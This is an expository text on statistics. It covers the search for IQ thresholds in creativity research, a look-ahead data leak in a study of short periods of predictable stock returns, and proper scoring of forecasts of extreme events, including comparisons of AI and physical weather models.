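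Weiss and colleagues used a more elaborate method, local structural equation modelling. A structural equation model treats several test scores as imperfect measures of one underlying ability, here creativity, and so separates that ability from each test's measurement error. The local version fits the model repeatedly at a series of IQ levels, giving people less weight the further their IQ is from the level in question. This shows how the model's estimates change with IQ without dividing people into groups.

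The method shows changes only in the quantities the analyst chooses to model. Weiss and colleagues tracked how much creativity varied among people of similar intelligence and how closely each test reflected creativity. Neither would change much if the slope of creativity on IQ fell from 0.3 to zero. A more direct test would estimate that slope at each IQ level and plot it. The plot would be flat if the relationship were a straight line, fall steeply at a breakpoint, and slope downwards if the relationship weakened gradually. The method's weighting blurs even a sharp break, so distinguishing a break from a curve requires many cases near the supposed breakpoint.

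### Three attempts to find the break

In *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013) were the first to look for the IQ threshold with segmented regression instead of fixing it at 120. They tested 297 adults recruited through a newspaper and university mailing lists. The participants listed uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer and answered three similar questions, such as what can make noise. Four students rated the ideas for creativity. The participants also reported their creative achievements in eight fields, from literature to cooking.

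| Measure of creativity | Breakpoint (IQ) | Davies test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 86 | Significant |
| Originality of the two best ideas | 104 | Significant |
| Average originality of all ideas | 120 | Not significant |
| Real-life achievement | None | Not significant |

Jauk and colleagues suggest that listing many ideas takes little intelligence, while producing many original ones takes more. That is possible, but the breakpoint near the traditional threshold of 120 failed the statistical test for breakpoints. They accepted it because the correlations below and above 120 still differed significantly, a comparison that range restriction can distort. For the number of ideas, the correlation was 0.56 below the breakpoint of 86 and 0.22 in the whole sample. Jauk and colleagues did not analyse the group below 86 separately because it was so small, so a few unusual people could have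 produced that breakpoint.

Sorjonen and colleagues noticed that the plots included several people with measured IQs of about 60, which was surprising for volunteers recruited through a newspaper and a mailing list. They suspected that some participants had come for the payment and made little effort, or had been ill or misunderstood the instructions. Any of these problems would lower both intelligence and creativity scores. This creates a correlation among low scorers but not among high scorers, because nobody gets a high score without trying.

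Sorjonen and colleagues simulated 6,000 data sets to see whether lost performance could create a false threshold. They gave each simulated person a true IQ and a true creativity score, then multiplied both by the same number between 0 and 1 to represent lost performance. In one example with 400 people, the true scores were unrelated, but the multiplied scores correlated at 0.31. There was a significant breakpoint at an IQ of exactly 120, with a correlation of 0.32 below it and −0.09 above it. The usual checks of the model's errors found no problems. False thresholds were most common in large samples and when the true correlation was weak.

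The simulation can't show that this happened in any study, and real lapses of effort may not lower both scores in the same proportion. But such lapses would explain why Jauk and colleagues found no threshold for real-life achievement, since reporting past achievements takes less effort than inventing uses for a hairdryer. Researchers can guard against this by recording effort during the test and checking whether the breakpoint remains when they exclude people who made little effort.

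Weiss and colleagues found no break in either a sample of 456 Austrians aged 13 to 20 or a sample of 438 adults. Intelligence and creativity correlated at 0.19 in the younger sample and 0.27 in the adult one. Segmented regression showed no significant change in slope, and the local models showed no systematic change along the IQ scale. They recommend abandoning the threshold.

Weiss and colleagues' samples were too small to support so firm a conclusion about a threshold at 120. Only 47 people in the younger sample and 43 in the adult one scored above the corresponding point. Suppose the slope did fall to zero there. If intelligence is normally distributed, the slopes below 120 would have to be about 0.21 and 0.30 in standard deviation units to produce the observed correlations. The standard error of the change in slope would be about 0.29 in both samples. A test at a breakpoint known in advance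 would then have only an 11% chance of detecting the change in the younger sample and a 17% chance in the adult one, and a search over many breakpoints would do worse. An 80% chance of detection would have required about 7,000 and 3,400 people, respectively.

Their data are more informative near the middle of the scale. By the same calculation, a slope that fell to zero at an IQ of 100 would have had about a 70% chance of showing up in the younger sample and more than a 90% chance in the adult one. Together, the two samples are therefore evidence against a complete break near average intelligence, but they provide little evidence about a break at 120.

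Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, had a far larger sample of 9,358 students aged 6 to 20, from twelve cohorts of a university enrichment programme in Hong Kong. Their mean IQ was about 120, so roughly half were above the traditional threshold. Chiang and colleagues measured creativity by the number of uses students listed for an object, and controlled for age, school grade, gender and cohort.

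With a breakpoint fixed at 120, the slope fell from 0.048 uses per IQ point below it to 0.025 above it, but the change was not significant (p = 0.11). The sample was probably large enough to detect a complete levelling-off. The overall slope was 0.037, so with half of the students on each side, a slope of zero above 120 would have required a slope of about 0.07 below it. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.014 for the change, a fifth of that drop. This is the best evidence so far against the strict version of the hypothesis, at least for the number of ideas and for students like these.

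Chiang and colleagues estimated the breakpoint from the data and found that the best single one was an IQ of 102, with a 95% interval from 97 to 104. Ten more IQ points were associated with about one more use below the breakpoint and about 0.3 more above it, compared with an average of 11.6 uses. In a wild bootstrap test, none of the 99 artificial data sets produced a statistic as large as the one from the real data. This gave p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 data sets.

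It is less certain that the bend reflects how intelligence and creativity are related. The measured IQs went down to 40, more than five standard deviations below the average of a group that had joined an enrichment programme. Chiang and colleagues deliberately kept unusual scores because removing them could hide a real bend, but this means low effort remains a possible explanation. The breakpoint also varied with age, from 110 among children under ten to 95 among those aged 17 to 20. The figure of 102 is therefore an average over groups with different breakpoints, so the overall slope would change gradually even if it changed sharply within each group.

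### When the spread changes instead of the slope

The threshold hypothesis grew out of a different claim by the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, whom researchers often name as its originator. He wrote that a high IQ is almost necessary for high creative ability but not sufficient. If so, people with low IQs are rarely very creative, while people with high IQs may or may not be. A plot of the two scores would form a triangle, with a nearly empty corner where IQ is low and creativity is high.

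A triangular plot can occur without a breakpoint. Suppose that creativity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10 for people with an IQ of 85 and between 0 and 20 for people with an IQ of 115, and that the upper limit rises steadily in between. The average then rises in a straight line from 5 to 10, while the standard deviation doubles from 2.9 to 5.8. Guilford and Christensen reported plots of this kind in 1973. According to Weiss and colleagues, 20 of the 25 plots for verbal tasks were triangular, but none had a break in the line, so Guilford and Christensen rejected the threshold hypothesis.

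The old test is also misleading when creativity scores vary more at high IQs. If the slope stays the same, the extra variation lowers the correlation there even without range restriction. A lower correlation above 120 could come from a real break, a narrower range of IQs, or a wider spread of creativity scores.

Researchers can test for a change of spread directly. The Breusch–Pagan test checks whether the squared deviations from a fitted line grow or shrink along the scale. Quantile regression fits separate lines to, say, the top and bottom tenths of creativity scores at each IQ, and a triangle would give the upper line a steeper slope. The Breusch–Pagan test was far from significant in both of Weiss and colleagues' samples (p = 0.42 and 0.28). They concluded that a threshold was very unlikely, but a line can bend while the scatter around it stays the same. Their result, like the steady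 variation in their local models, is stronger evidence against Guilford's triangle than against a break. Chiang and colleagues did find unequal spread, but this may only be because counts of ideas tend to vary more when their average is higher.

Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, tested the triangular pattern with necessary condition analysis, which draws a ceiling over the points in the plot and measures the empty area above it. Across eight studies with 12,255 people in total, they found consistent support for intelligence as a necessary condition for creativity, but considered the evidence for a threshold mixed.

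An empty corner is weaker evidence than it looks, because extreme scores are rare. If IQ and creativity were unrelated and normally distributed, only about one person in 1,900 would be two standard deviations below average on one and two above average on the other, so that corner would usually be empty in a study of 300 people. Sorjonen and colleagues point out that if most people score high on the intelligence test and low on the creativity test, this skew alone can make the method indicate a strong effect. Weiss and colleagues add that the method doesn't account for sampling error and is very sensitive to outliers. A fair test would compare the empty area with the empty area in random pairings of the same scores.

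### What to report about a break

Anyone who claims that a predictor works only in part of the range should report the slope on each side with its confidence interval. In one of their models, Chiang and colleagues give intervals of 0.048 to 0.133 below an IQ of 102 and 0.013 to 0.035 above it. The second interval excludes zero, so intelligence remained informative above the breakpoint, but less so. Reporting only that the relationship was "significant below and not significant above" would not show whether a predictor stops working above the breakpoint, since a slope can miss significance just because the group is small.

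The report should also give the interval for the breakpoint and the range searched. In the Hong Kong data, the search ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of IQ. The lower end of the interval, 97, is at about the 5th percentile if the scores are roughly normal, so finding a lower breakpoint was hardly possible.

Readers also need to know how many cases lie inside the regime. With the mean and standard deviation that Chiang and colleagues report, only about a tenth of the students would score below 102. The steeper slope is therefore estimated from fewer than a thousand of the 9,358 students, and the change in slope accounts for about 0.15% of the variation in creativity. More than half of the general population scores below 102, so the steeper slope would matter more in that population if it held there too.

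The broken line should then be compared with a straight one, and the comparison must include a penalty for searching for the breakpoint. Chiang and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each quantity estimated from the data. Lower values are better, and the line with a bend at 102 beat the straight line by 2.19 points, a small margin. Their figures imply that they penalized the change in slope but not the breakpoint, although they chose both from the data. Including the missing penalty would add about 9.1 points to the broken line's score and put the straight line ahead by about 7. It would also eliminate the 8.89-point lead that the breakpoint of 102 had over the breakpoint of 120 that they had fixed in advance.

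Finally, researchers should compare how well the broken line and a smooth curve predict the same scores, preferably from people whose data were not used to choose either model. Chiang and colleagues fitted several curves and concluded that all of them showed a change at about 102. But a quadratic curve turns at its peak, so a turning point at 102 would mean that creativity declines above it, whereas their broken line keeps rising. They also put the midpoint of a logistic curve at 102, but such a curve rises fastest at its midpoint and levels off later. Because 102 means something different in each model, the agreement is weak support for a break.

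## Finding the regime in advance: short periods of predictable stock returns

An analyst who knows a student's IQ can tell which side of a proposed breakpoint the student is on before seeing the creativity score. Identifying the regime in advance is harder when the regime is a period of time. An investor who believes that returns are predictable only in some periods has to decide whether the current period is one of them using only past data. A recent dispute in finance was about a study that had accidentally used later data to identify these periods.

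Economists have long tried to predict the stock market's excess return, which is its return minus the return on short-term government debt. Most studies fit a single slope to decades of data, and the resulting forecasts rarely beat the average of all past excess returns. That average is a natural fallback forecast wherever a predictor is uninformative.

In *Pockets of Predictability*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) argued that US stock returns are predictable in short periods, which they call pockets, separated by long periods with no predictability. They used four standard predictors: the dividend–price ratio (the past year's dividends divided by the current price), the yield on three-month Treasury bills, the term spread (the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield) and the recent variance of returns.

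### Forecasting returns and recognising pockets

The method has two steps, which the researchers repeat for every trading day. The first is a regression whose slope can change over time:

r(t+1) = β(t)·x(t) + error,

where r(t+1) is tomorrow's excess return, x(t) is today's value of the predictor and β(t) is today's slope. To estimate the slope, the researchers use the past two and a half years of data and give each day the weight 1 − a², where a is the day's age as a fraction of that window. A day from last week counts almost fully, a day from 15 months ago counts three quarters as much, and anything older than two and a half years counts for nothing.

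The second step determines whether to trust the resulting forecast. Let f be the forecast from this local regression and m the historical average. For each past day the researchers calculate

D = (r − m)² − (r − f)²,

which is positive when the local forecast was closer to the actual return. They then fit a straight line through the past year's values of D, again giving recent days more weight. If the line's current value is above zero, the market is in a pocket and they use the local forecast for tomorrow. Otherwise they use the historical average.

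A 2021 draft of the study reports results for daily returns up to the end of 2016. About 15% of days fell in pockets for the dividend–price ratio and the term spread, and 24% for the Treasury bill yield. The term spread explained 1.47% of the variance in returns inside pockets and almost none outside. The 1.47% is high for daily returns, since none of the four predictors explained more than about 0.05% over the whole sample. For all four predictors, the local forecasts were significantly more accurate than the historical average inside pockets and less accurate outside them.

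The draft also measured what an investor could have earned by moving money between stocks and Treasury bills according to the forecasts. The usual measure is alpha, the part of a portfolio's return that its exposure to the market does not explain. Alpha was between 1.7% and 3.6% a year for single predictors and above 6% for the two best combinations of forecasts.

### How future data entered the rule

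*Pockets of Predictability: A Replication* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2024) found that the code didn't match the method in the article because it used a two-sided window, which includes data from both before and after the day in question. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann confirmed the error in their reply, *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba* (2024), and traced it to the second step. They had compiled an old function from earlier work with two-sided windows under a name that suggested it was one-sided. The return forecasts used only past data, but the rule for recognising pockets also used later returns.

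Suppose the local forecast is worthless, and a fair coin decides each day whether it beats the historical average. A win scores +1 and a loss scores −1. If an analyst puts a day in a pocket whenever at least two of the three preceding days were wins, the average score inside pockets is zero, because past tosses don't affect the next one.

Now suppose the analyst looks at the day before, the day itself and the day after. Four of the eight possible results contain at least two wins: win–win–win, win–win–loss, win–loss–win and loss–win–win. The middle day is a win in three of those four. The average score is therefore +0.5 inside pockets and −0.5 outside, although the coin is fair throughout.

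A longer window makes the effect smaller on each day, but even a small effect becomes statistically significant over a long history. With a 251-day window centred on each day, the average score inside pockets is about 0.05. In a history of 10,000 days, about 5,000 would fall in pockets, and an average of 0.05 over that many independent days is about 3.6 standard errors above zero. An analyst who didn't know about the leak would report a p-value below 0.001.

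### The corrected results

When Cakici and colleagues limited the rule to past data, many more pockets appeared. Most were very short, and some lasted a single day. Farmer and colleagues accept that the evidence of predictability inside these pockets is notably weaker and often disappears. Cakici and colleagues conclude that the correction invalidates most of the original findings. Many of the results still held for two other series, the difference in returns between small and large companies and the difference between cheap and expensive ones. The final version of the replication appeared in August 2025 in the same journal as the original.

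Messore (2025) repeated the comparison on data from 1926 to 2024 in her master's thesis, *Daily Returns Predictability*. She also found that the one-sided rule gave more and shorter pockets, and that forecast accuracy and investment gains both moved closer to those of the historical average.

The number of short pockets rose partly because the corrected rule is much noisier. Its one-sided window puts the day being estimated at the end of the fitted line, where an error in the slope has the most effect, instead of at the middle, where it has none. If the values of D are independent from day to day and both windows reach one year from that day, the standard error of the line's value on that day is about 2.7 times as large with the one-sided window as with the two-sided one. The line then often crosses zero by chance, and each crossing starts or ends a pocket.

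### The reply

Farmer and colleagues argue that the error affects only whether investors could have recognised the pockets at the time, and that the pockets may still exist. They compare the pockets with recessions. Several studies have found that returns are more predictable in recessions, although economists can date a recession only months after it starts.

The comparison with recessions is weak because economists date recessions mainly from output, income and employment, whereas the two-sided rule selected days by the accuracy of the forecasts themselves. The rule would therefore have found pockets even in random data. Farmer and colleagues also warn against taking the analogy too far, because future returns may have biased the pockets.

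Their main response is a revised method that uses only past data to recognise pockets. They first cap the most extreme 2.5% of forecasts at each end. Each day they then regress recent returns on recent forecasts, which gives a multiplier λ for the next forecast. They keep λ between 0 and 1 and replace it with

λ / (1 + g), with g = 2,

so that even a forecast with a perfect recent record shrinks to a third of its size. This smoothing makes the forecasts, and therefore D, less volatile. They also replace the fitted line in the second step with a weighted average, and count a pocket only after that average has stayed above zero for 21 trading days. In the 2021 draft they had decided against a minimum length because it would delay recognition.

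With the new method, between 27% and 32% of days fall in pockets. Inside pockets, forecasts based on the Treasury bill yield and the term spread beat the historical average at the 5% significance level, and those based on the variance of returns beat it at the 10% level. Forecasts based on the dividend–price ratio did not beat it significantly. For all four predictors, accuracy relative to the historical average was significantly higher inside pockets than outside. Alpha ranges from 2.7% to 5.5% a year, higher than in the 2021 draft.

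Farmer and colleagues conclude that all their main findings hold, but the relationship inside pockets is now far weaker, with the term spread explaining 0.083% of the variance instead of 1.47%. For the Treasury bill yield, the fitted relationship is stronger outside pockets than inside. Farmer and colleagues also chose the revisions after learning that the corrected rule performed poorly, and tested them on the same historical data. Most results held when they tried other amounts of smoothing and other windows, except when the window for recognising pockets was only six months long.

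### 19,440 versions of one method

*The Devil in the Details* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2025) tested the revised method more broadly. It identified nine choices in the method that had reasonable alternatives, such as how strongly to smooth the forecasts or how long a pocket must last. Each choice has two to six options, which gives 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 19,440 versions of the method.

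In most of these versions, forecasts inside pockets were not significantly more accurate than the historical average. Typical accuracy was also about the same inside pockets as over the whole period, so recognising pockets added little. The version in the reply was among the very best. The table shows the results for one of its combined forecasts, which averages the forecasts for the four predictors and uses the historical average for any predictor that is not in a pocket.

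| Single change to the revised method | Alpha per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.51% |
| No minimum length for a pocket | About 4.2% |
| No cap on extreme forecasts | Below 3.0% |
| Fitted line instead of an average in the second step | 1.65% |
| Smoothing towards the historical average instead of zero | 1.05% |

Farmer and colleagues used a fitted line in the original article, and wrote in the reply that leaving it out was "not important to our results". But with a one-sided window, fitting a line instead of taking an average nearly doubles the standard error of the current value. They would have been right if the window were two-sided, because the line and the average then give the same value at the middle. They had also smoothed towards the historical average in an earlier draft of the reply.

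The proportion of the 19,440 versions that failed isn't the probability that the method is wrong, because the versions overlap heavily and some are less sensible than others. For example, some let the multiplier λ range from −1 to 2, which undoes part of the smoothing that the corrected rule seems to need. The single changes in the table are better evidence, because each one leaves the rest of the revised method intact.

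The gains also come mostly from older data. After 1989, the typical alpha across all versions was close to zero. The version in the reply still had significant alphas in those years, but none remained significant once Cakici and colleagues subtracted trading costs of 0.05% per trade. They also found another, less serious leak. The original code scaled the investor's positions using the variance of returns over the whole sample, which nobody could have known at the time.

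### Guarding against hindsight

A pattern in past returns can be real even if no investor could have exploited it at the time. A 2017 draft of *Pockets of Predictability* offered such an explanation, in which investors gradually learn about companies' profits. Suppose profits begin to grow faster and investors take a year to become sure of it. Prices rise as their confidence grows. In hindsight, returns were high that year, and any variable that changed at about the same time seems to have predicted them. But if investors judged the evidence correctly at each step, nobody had reason to expect above-average returns beforehand. The later drafts assume instead that investors react too slowly to news, which would make some returns predictable in advance.

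The most direct safeguard against hindsight is to fix the rule before looking at the outcomes. Researchers can publicly register the regime variable, the window, the cut-off and the fallback forecast. They then need only one significance test, but they lose statistical power if the rule identifies the regime poorly. If half of the days it selects are outside the regime, the correlation among the selected days falls by about half, and detecting it takes about four times as many selected days.

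Trying many rules also reduces power if researchers report every attempt and correct for the number of rules tried. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by that number. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, testing 20 rules then requires about 1.9 times as many cases as testing one, and testing 19,440 rules requires about 3.9 times as many. This correction is too strict when many rules are nearly the same, as they are here. Judging a method by its typical version avoids the correction, but can miss a real effect that only a few well-designed versions detect.

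Using one-sided data also reduces power. Even with a simple weighted average in place of the fitted line, dropping the later half of the window raises the standard error by about 40%. Detection is also slow, because with the weights that Farmer and colleagues used, the average forecast error in a one-year window is four and a half months old. A pocket of a few months could therefore end before the rule detected it. Fitting a line reduces the delay but makes the estimate noisier again.

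An untouched test period protects against choices that researchers made, knowingly or not, because they suited the data. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 published variables used to predict which stocks will outperform others. Returns on portfolios built from these variables were 26% lower in the years after the original sample ended, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of searching through data, and attribute the further fall to investors trading on the published results.

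Setting data aside for such a test makes a small effect harder to detect. If a test on the full sample would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a test on one third of it would have only about a 37% chance. The loss can be worse when the regime is a period of time, because the cases inside it are clustered. The 2021 draft found only seven pockets for the term spread, so a third of the sample might contain just two or three.

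Waiting for new data would have been practical if the original results had been right. If the predictor explained 1.47% of the variance inside pockets, a researcher would need about 530 days in pockets for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. With pockets making up 15% of trading days, that would take about 14 years. In the revised results, the dividend–price ratio explains 0.099% of the variance inside pockets, which make up 27% of days. The same test would need about 7,900 days in pockets, which would take more than a century. Researchers could instead apply the unchanged rule to stock markets in other countries, but these markets tend to rise and fall together, so ten of them would provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

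## How to score a predictor in the cases that matter: forecasts of extreme events

An average over every case can hide a predictor that works in only a few of them. Scoring only the cases that matter creates a different problem. If a harbour master compares storm forecasts using only the days on which a storm came, for example, this rewards forecasters for predicting a storm every day.

Suppose there are 5 storms in 100 days, and three forecasters state the probability of a storm each morning. One always says 100%. Another always says 5%, the long-run frequency. The third has some skill and says 40% on ten days, four of which are stormy, and 1% on the rest. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

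| Forecaster | Brier score on the 5 storm days | Brier score on all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 | 0.950 |
| Always 5% | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| 40% on ten days, 1% on the rest | 0.48 | 0.034 |

A forecaster who always predicts a storm gets a perfect score if only storm days are counted. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma in their 2015 paper, *Forecaster's Dilemma*, and point out that public debate judges forecasters in much this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. Economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis became famous, but in a newspaper survey of economic forecasters that Lerch and colleagues cite, those who did best on extreme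 outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Selecting cases by outcome or beforehand

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a storm is p and states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of a storm is p but reports q. The expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so it is lowest when q equals p. If only storm days are scored, the second term disappears, and the remaining term, p(1 − q)², falls until q reaches 100%, for any p above zero.

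Giving storm days extra weight is a milder form of the same mistake. If each storm day counts ten times, a forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is p gets the best expected score by stating 10p / (10p + 1 − p), which turns a 5% belief into a 34% forecast. Similarly, when forecasting a quantity such as rainfall, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of heavily weighted outcomes in proportion to their weights.

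Selecting cases by information available beforehand doesn't have this effect. If the harbour master scores only the days that follow an evening of low air pressure, the expected score on those days still includes both the term for a storm and the term for no storm. The forecaster does best by stating the true chance of a storm given low pressure, and forecasts on other days don't affect the score. A regime variable known in advance can therefore define the cases to score.

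The information used to select cases must also be outside the forecasters' control. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes a hypothetical weather agency comparing two systems on heavy rain, defined as at least 20 mm in an hour. System B has access to System A's forecast before issuing its own. If the agency scores every hour in which either forecast reaches 20 mm, B can add favourable cases by forecasting 20 mm whenever that is likely to score better than A's forecast. If the agency scores only the hours in which A forecasts at least 20 mm, B cannot gain by misreporting, but A can avoid comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

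### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A better way to emphasise extremes is to score every case but give more weight to questions about extreme values. Suppose a forecaster gives a full probability distribution for tomorrow's highest wind speed. Let F(z) be the stated probability that the speed will be at most z, and let y be the speed that occurs. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

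CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each speed z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question of whether the wind will stay at or below z. The CRPS adds up these scores over all speeds. The threshold-weighted version gives some of the questions more weight:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

To focus on dangerous winds, an analyst can set w(z) to 1 above 100 km/h and to 0 below. The weight depends on the threshold z, not on the wind speed that occurs, so a calm day still counts against a forecaster who predicted winds above 100 km/h. Because each Brier score is proper, the weighted sum is proper too.

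Suppose the wind has a 20% chance of reaching 120 km/h and will otherwise reach 80 km/h. An honest forecaster's F(z) is 0.8 between 100 and 120 km/h. This forecaster scores 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 if the wind reaches only 80 km/h and 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 if it reaches 120 km/h, an average of 3.2. A forecaster who rules out 120 km/h scores 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, an average of 4. A forecaster who is certain of 120 km/h scores 20 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 16, because the first case is four times as likely.

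Lerch and colleagues compared such scores in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a signal and noise, and the noise contributed two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal, the "unconditional" one knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, and the "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | twCRPS, weight on the highest 5% |
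|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist wins on the highest outcomes because most of them are due more to luck than to the signal. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages 0.67, so on average the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. With a much stronger signal, the perfect forecaster won on the extreme cases too. The dilemma is therefore worst for the events that are hardest to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

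The threshold-weighted score ranks the extremist last but barely separates the other two forecasters. That is a general weakness of such scores. Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts, and the weighted scores had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. Statistical theory predicts this when one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, because the most powerful test then compares the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to all the data, including the ordinary cases.

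At very high thresholds, the weighted scores can favour the worse forecast. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the smallest probability gets the best score. An event with a 1% daily chance has a 37% probability of not occurring in 100 days, in which case a forecaster who called it impossible scores best. Another simulation drew 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes. As the threshold rose, tests based on the weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast that made extremes too rare. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) also gives theoretical reasons to doubt that proper scores can verify how a forecast behaves far into the extremes, though the scores can still rank imperfect forecasts.

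### Forecasts of growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues then scored four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. Two simple models predicted each variable from its own past values. One had fixed parameters, while in the other the parameters and the size of the typical error could change over time. Two larger models also used other economic variables.

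Over all quarters, the simple model with changing parameters was best. Its average CRPS for growth in the current quarter was 0.292, compared with 0.330 for the fixed model. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the quarters with growth below about 0.1%, roughly a tenth of the total, the fixed model scored slightly better, at 0.654 against 0.659. Its advantage was larger for forecasts four quarters ahead, at 0.870 against 0.970. The fixed model generally gave wider ranges of possible growth, which probably helped it in the weak quarters.

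For inflation, the restricted scores made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is implausible because forecasters know much more about the current quarter. Threshold-weighted scores largely removed both oddities. For weak growth in the current quarter, the model with changing parameters scored 0.052 and the fixed one 0.062. However, the differences between models were usually less significant than under the ordinary CRPS, and only about eleven quarters fell in each extreme group.

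### When the forecast is a single number

Many forecasters give only one number, such as tomorrow's temperature. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes in that case. Taggart found one by splitting the squared error into two parts, one for each side of a threshold a. Each part rewards forecasters who state the average outcome they truly expect, and the two add up to the ordinary squared error. With x as the forecast and y as the outcome, the part for values above the threshold is as follows.

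| Case | Score above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Forecast and outcome both above a | (x − y)² |
| Miss: only the outcome above a | (y − a)² |
| False alarm: only the forecast above a | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |
| Both below a | 0 |

With a threshold of 35, a forecast of 33 and an outcome of 37 give a score of 4 for the part of the squared error above the threshold. A forecast of 37 and an outcome of 33 give 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases, and the part for values below the threshold is the remainder.

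The false alarm receives three times the penalty because the score reflects losses from decisions based on the forecast. Suppose investors buy an asset only if its forecast value exceeds its price. If the forecast is 37 and the true value is 33, investors facing prices between 35 and 37 buy and lose 2 to 4, or 3 on average. If the forecast is 33 and the true value is 37, the same investors don't buy and miss profits of 0 to 2, or 1 on average. Taggart shows that the score is proportional to such losses, averaged over all prices above the threshold.

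In an artificial example with 10,000 cases, two systems had overall squared errors of 4.14 and 4.02, which did not differ significantly. The first system had much less error than the second below a threshold of 10 (0.61 against 2.65) and much more above it (3.53 against 1.36). A user could therefore do better than either system alone by following the first when both forecasts are low and the second when both are high.

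The choice of score has recently mattered in a dispute over whether AI weather models can forecast record-breaking weather. These models learn from past weather data, whereas conventional ones solve physical equations. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, measured forecast errors on records set in 2020, including more than 160,000 local heat records. HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF, beat all the AI models at almost every lead time.

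In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same ranking for 2022 when they scored only the records that occurred. With Taggart's score, HRES was worse than all three AI models for forecasts many days ahead. HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of its predicted records did not occur. Aurora, one of the AI models compared, predicted 0.38 times as many as occurred. It missed 73% of the heat records, compared with 47% for HRES, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms.

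Neither ranking shows which model is better. Scoring only observed records ignores HRES's false alarms, while Taggart's score penalises them heavily and favours AI models trained to minimise squared error. Biegert and colleagues found that the models carried similar amounts of information about records and differed mainly in calibration, or how well their stated values matched what happened on average. Zhang and colleagues, who knew of the dilemma, also tested the models on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the old record. HRES won that test too, which is stronger evidence for it, although the test leaves out records that a model fails to predict.

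The single numbers also mean different things, because AI models trained on squared error estimate the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES calculates one possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this mismatch by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent a range of outcomes. It defined the record thresholds from data up to 2017 and scored every case in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for heat records 24% better than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble, and its threshold-weighted scores for heat extremes were 22% to 24% better. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records lay above every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. These results cover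 one variable in one year, but the test is much fairer than comparing errors on observed records alone.

### Average correlation and the value of a fallback

Researchers who test a predictor on many tasks often average its correlations with the outcome. Suppose predictor A has a correlation of 0.7 on 4 of 20 tasks and zero on the rest, while predictor B has a correlation of 0.2 on all 20. The average is 0.14 for A and 0.20 for B, so B appears better.

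A user who knows which four tasks A predicts well can do better with A than with B. A explains 0.7² = 49% of the variance on those tasks. On the other sixteen, the user ignores A and uses the fallback forecast, the average outcome, which explains none of the variance. The mean explained variance across all twenty tasks is then 4 × 0.49 / 20 = 0.098, compared with 0.04 for B.

Mean explained variance ranks the predictors correctly for a user who can recognise the regime, and mean correlation ranks them correctly for a user who cannot. Suppose the predictor and outcome on each task are rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the user forecasts b times the predictor, the average squared error is 1 − 2br + b², where r is the task's correlation. Forecasting the average outcome gives an error of 1, so using the predictor reduces the error by 2br − b². A user who knows r can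 set b = r and reduce the error by r², the explained variance. A user who cannot tell the tasks apart has to choose one b for all of them. The best choice is the mean correlation, which reduces the average error by the square of that mean, or 0.0196 for A and 0.04 for B.

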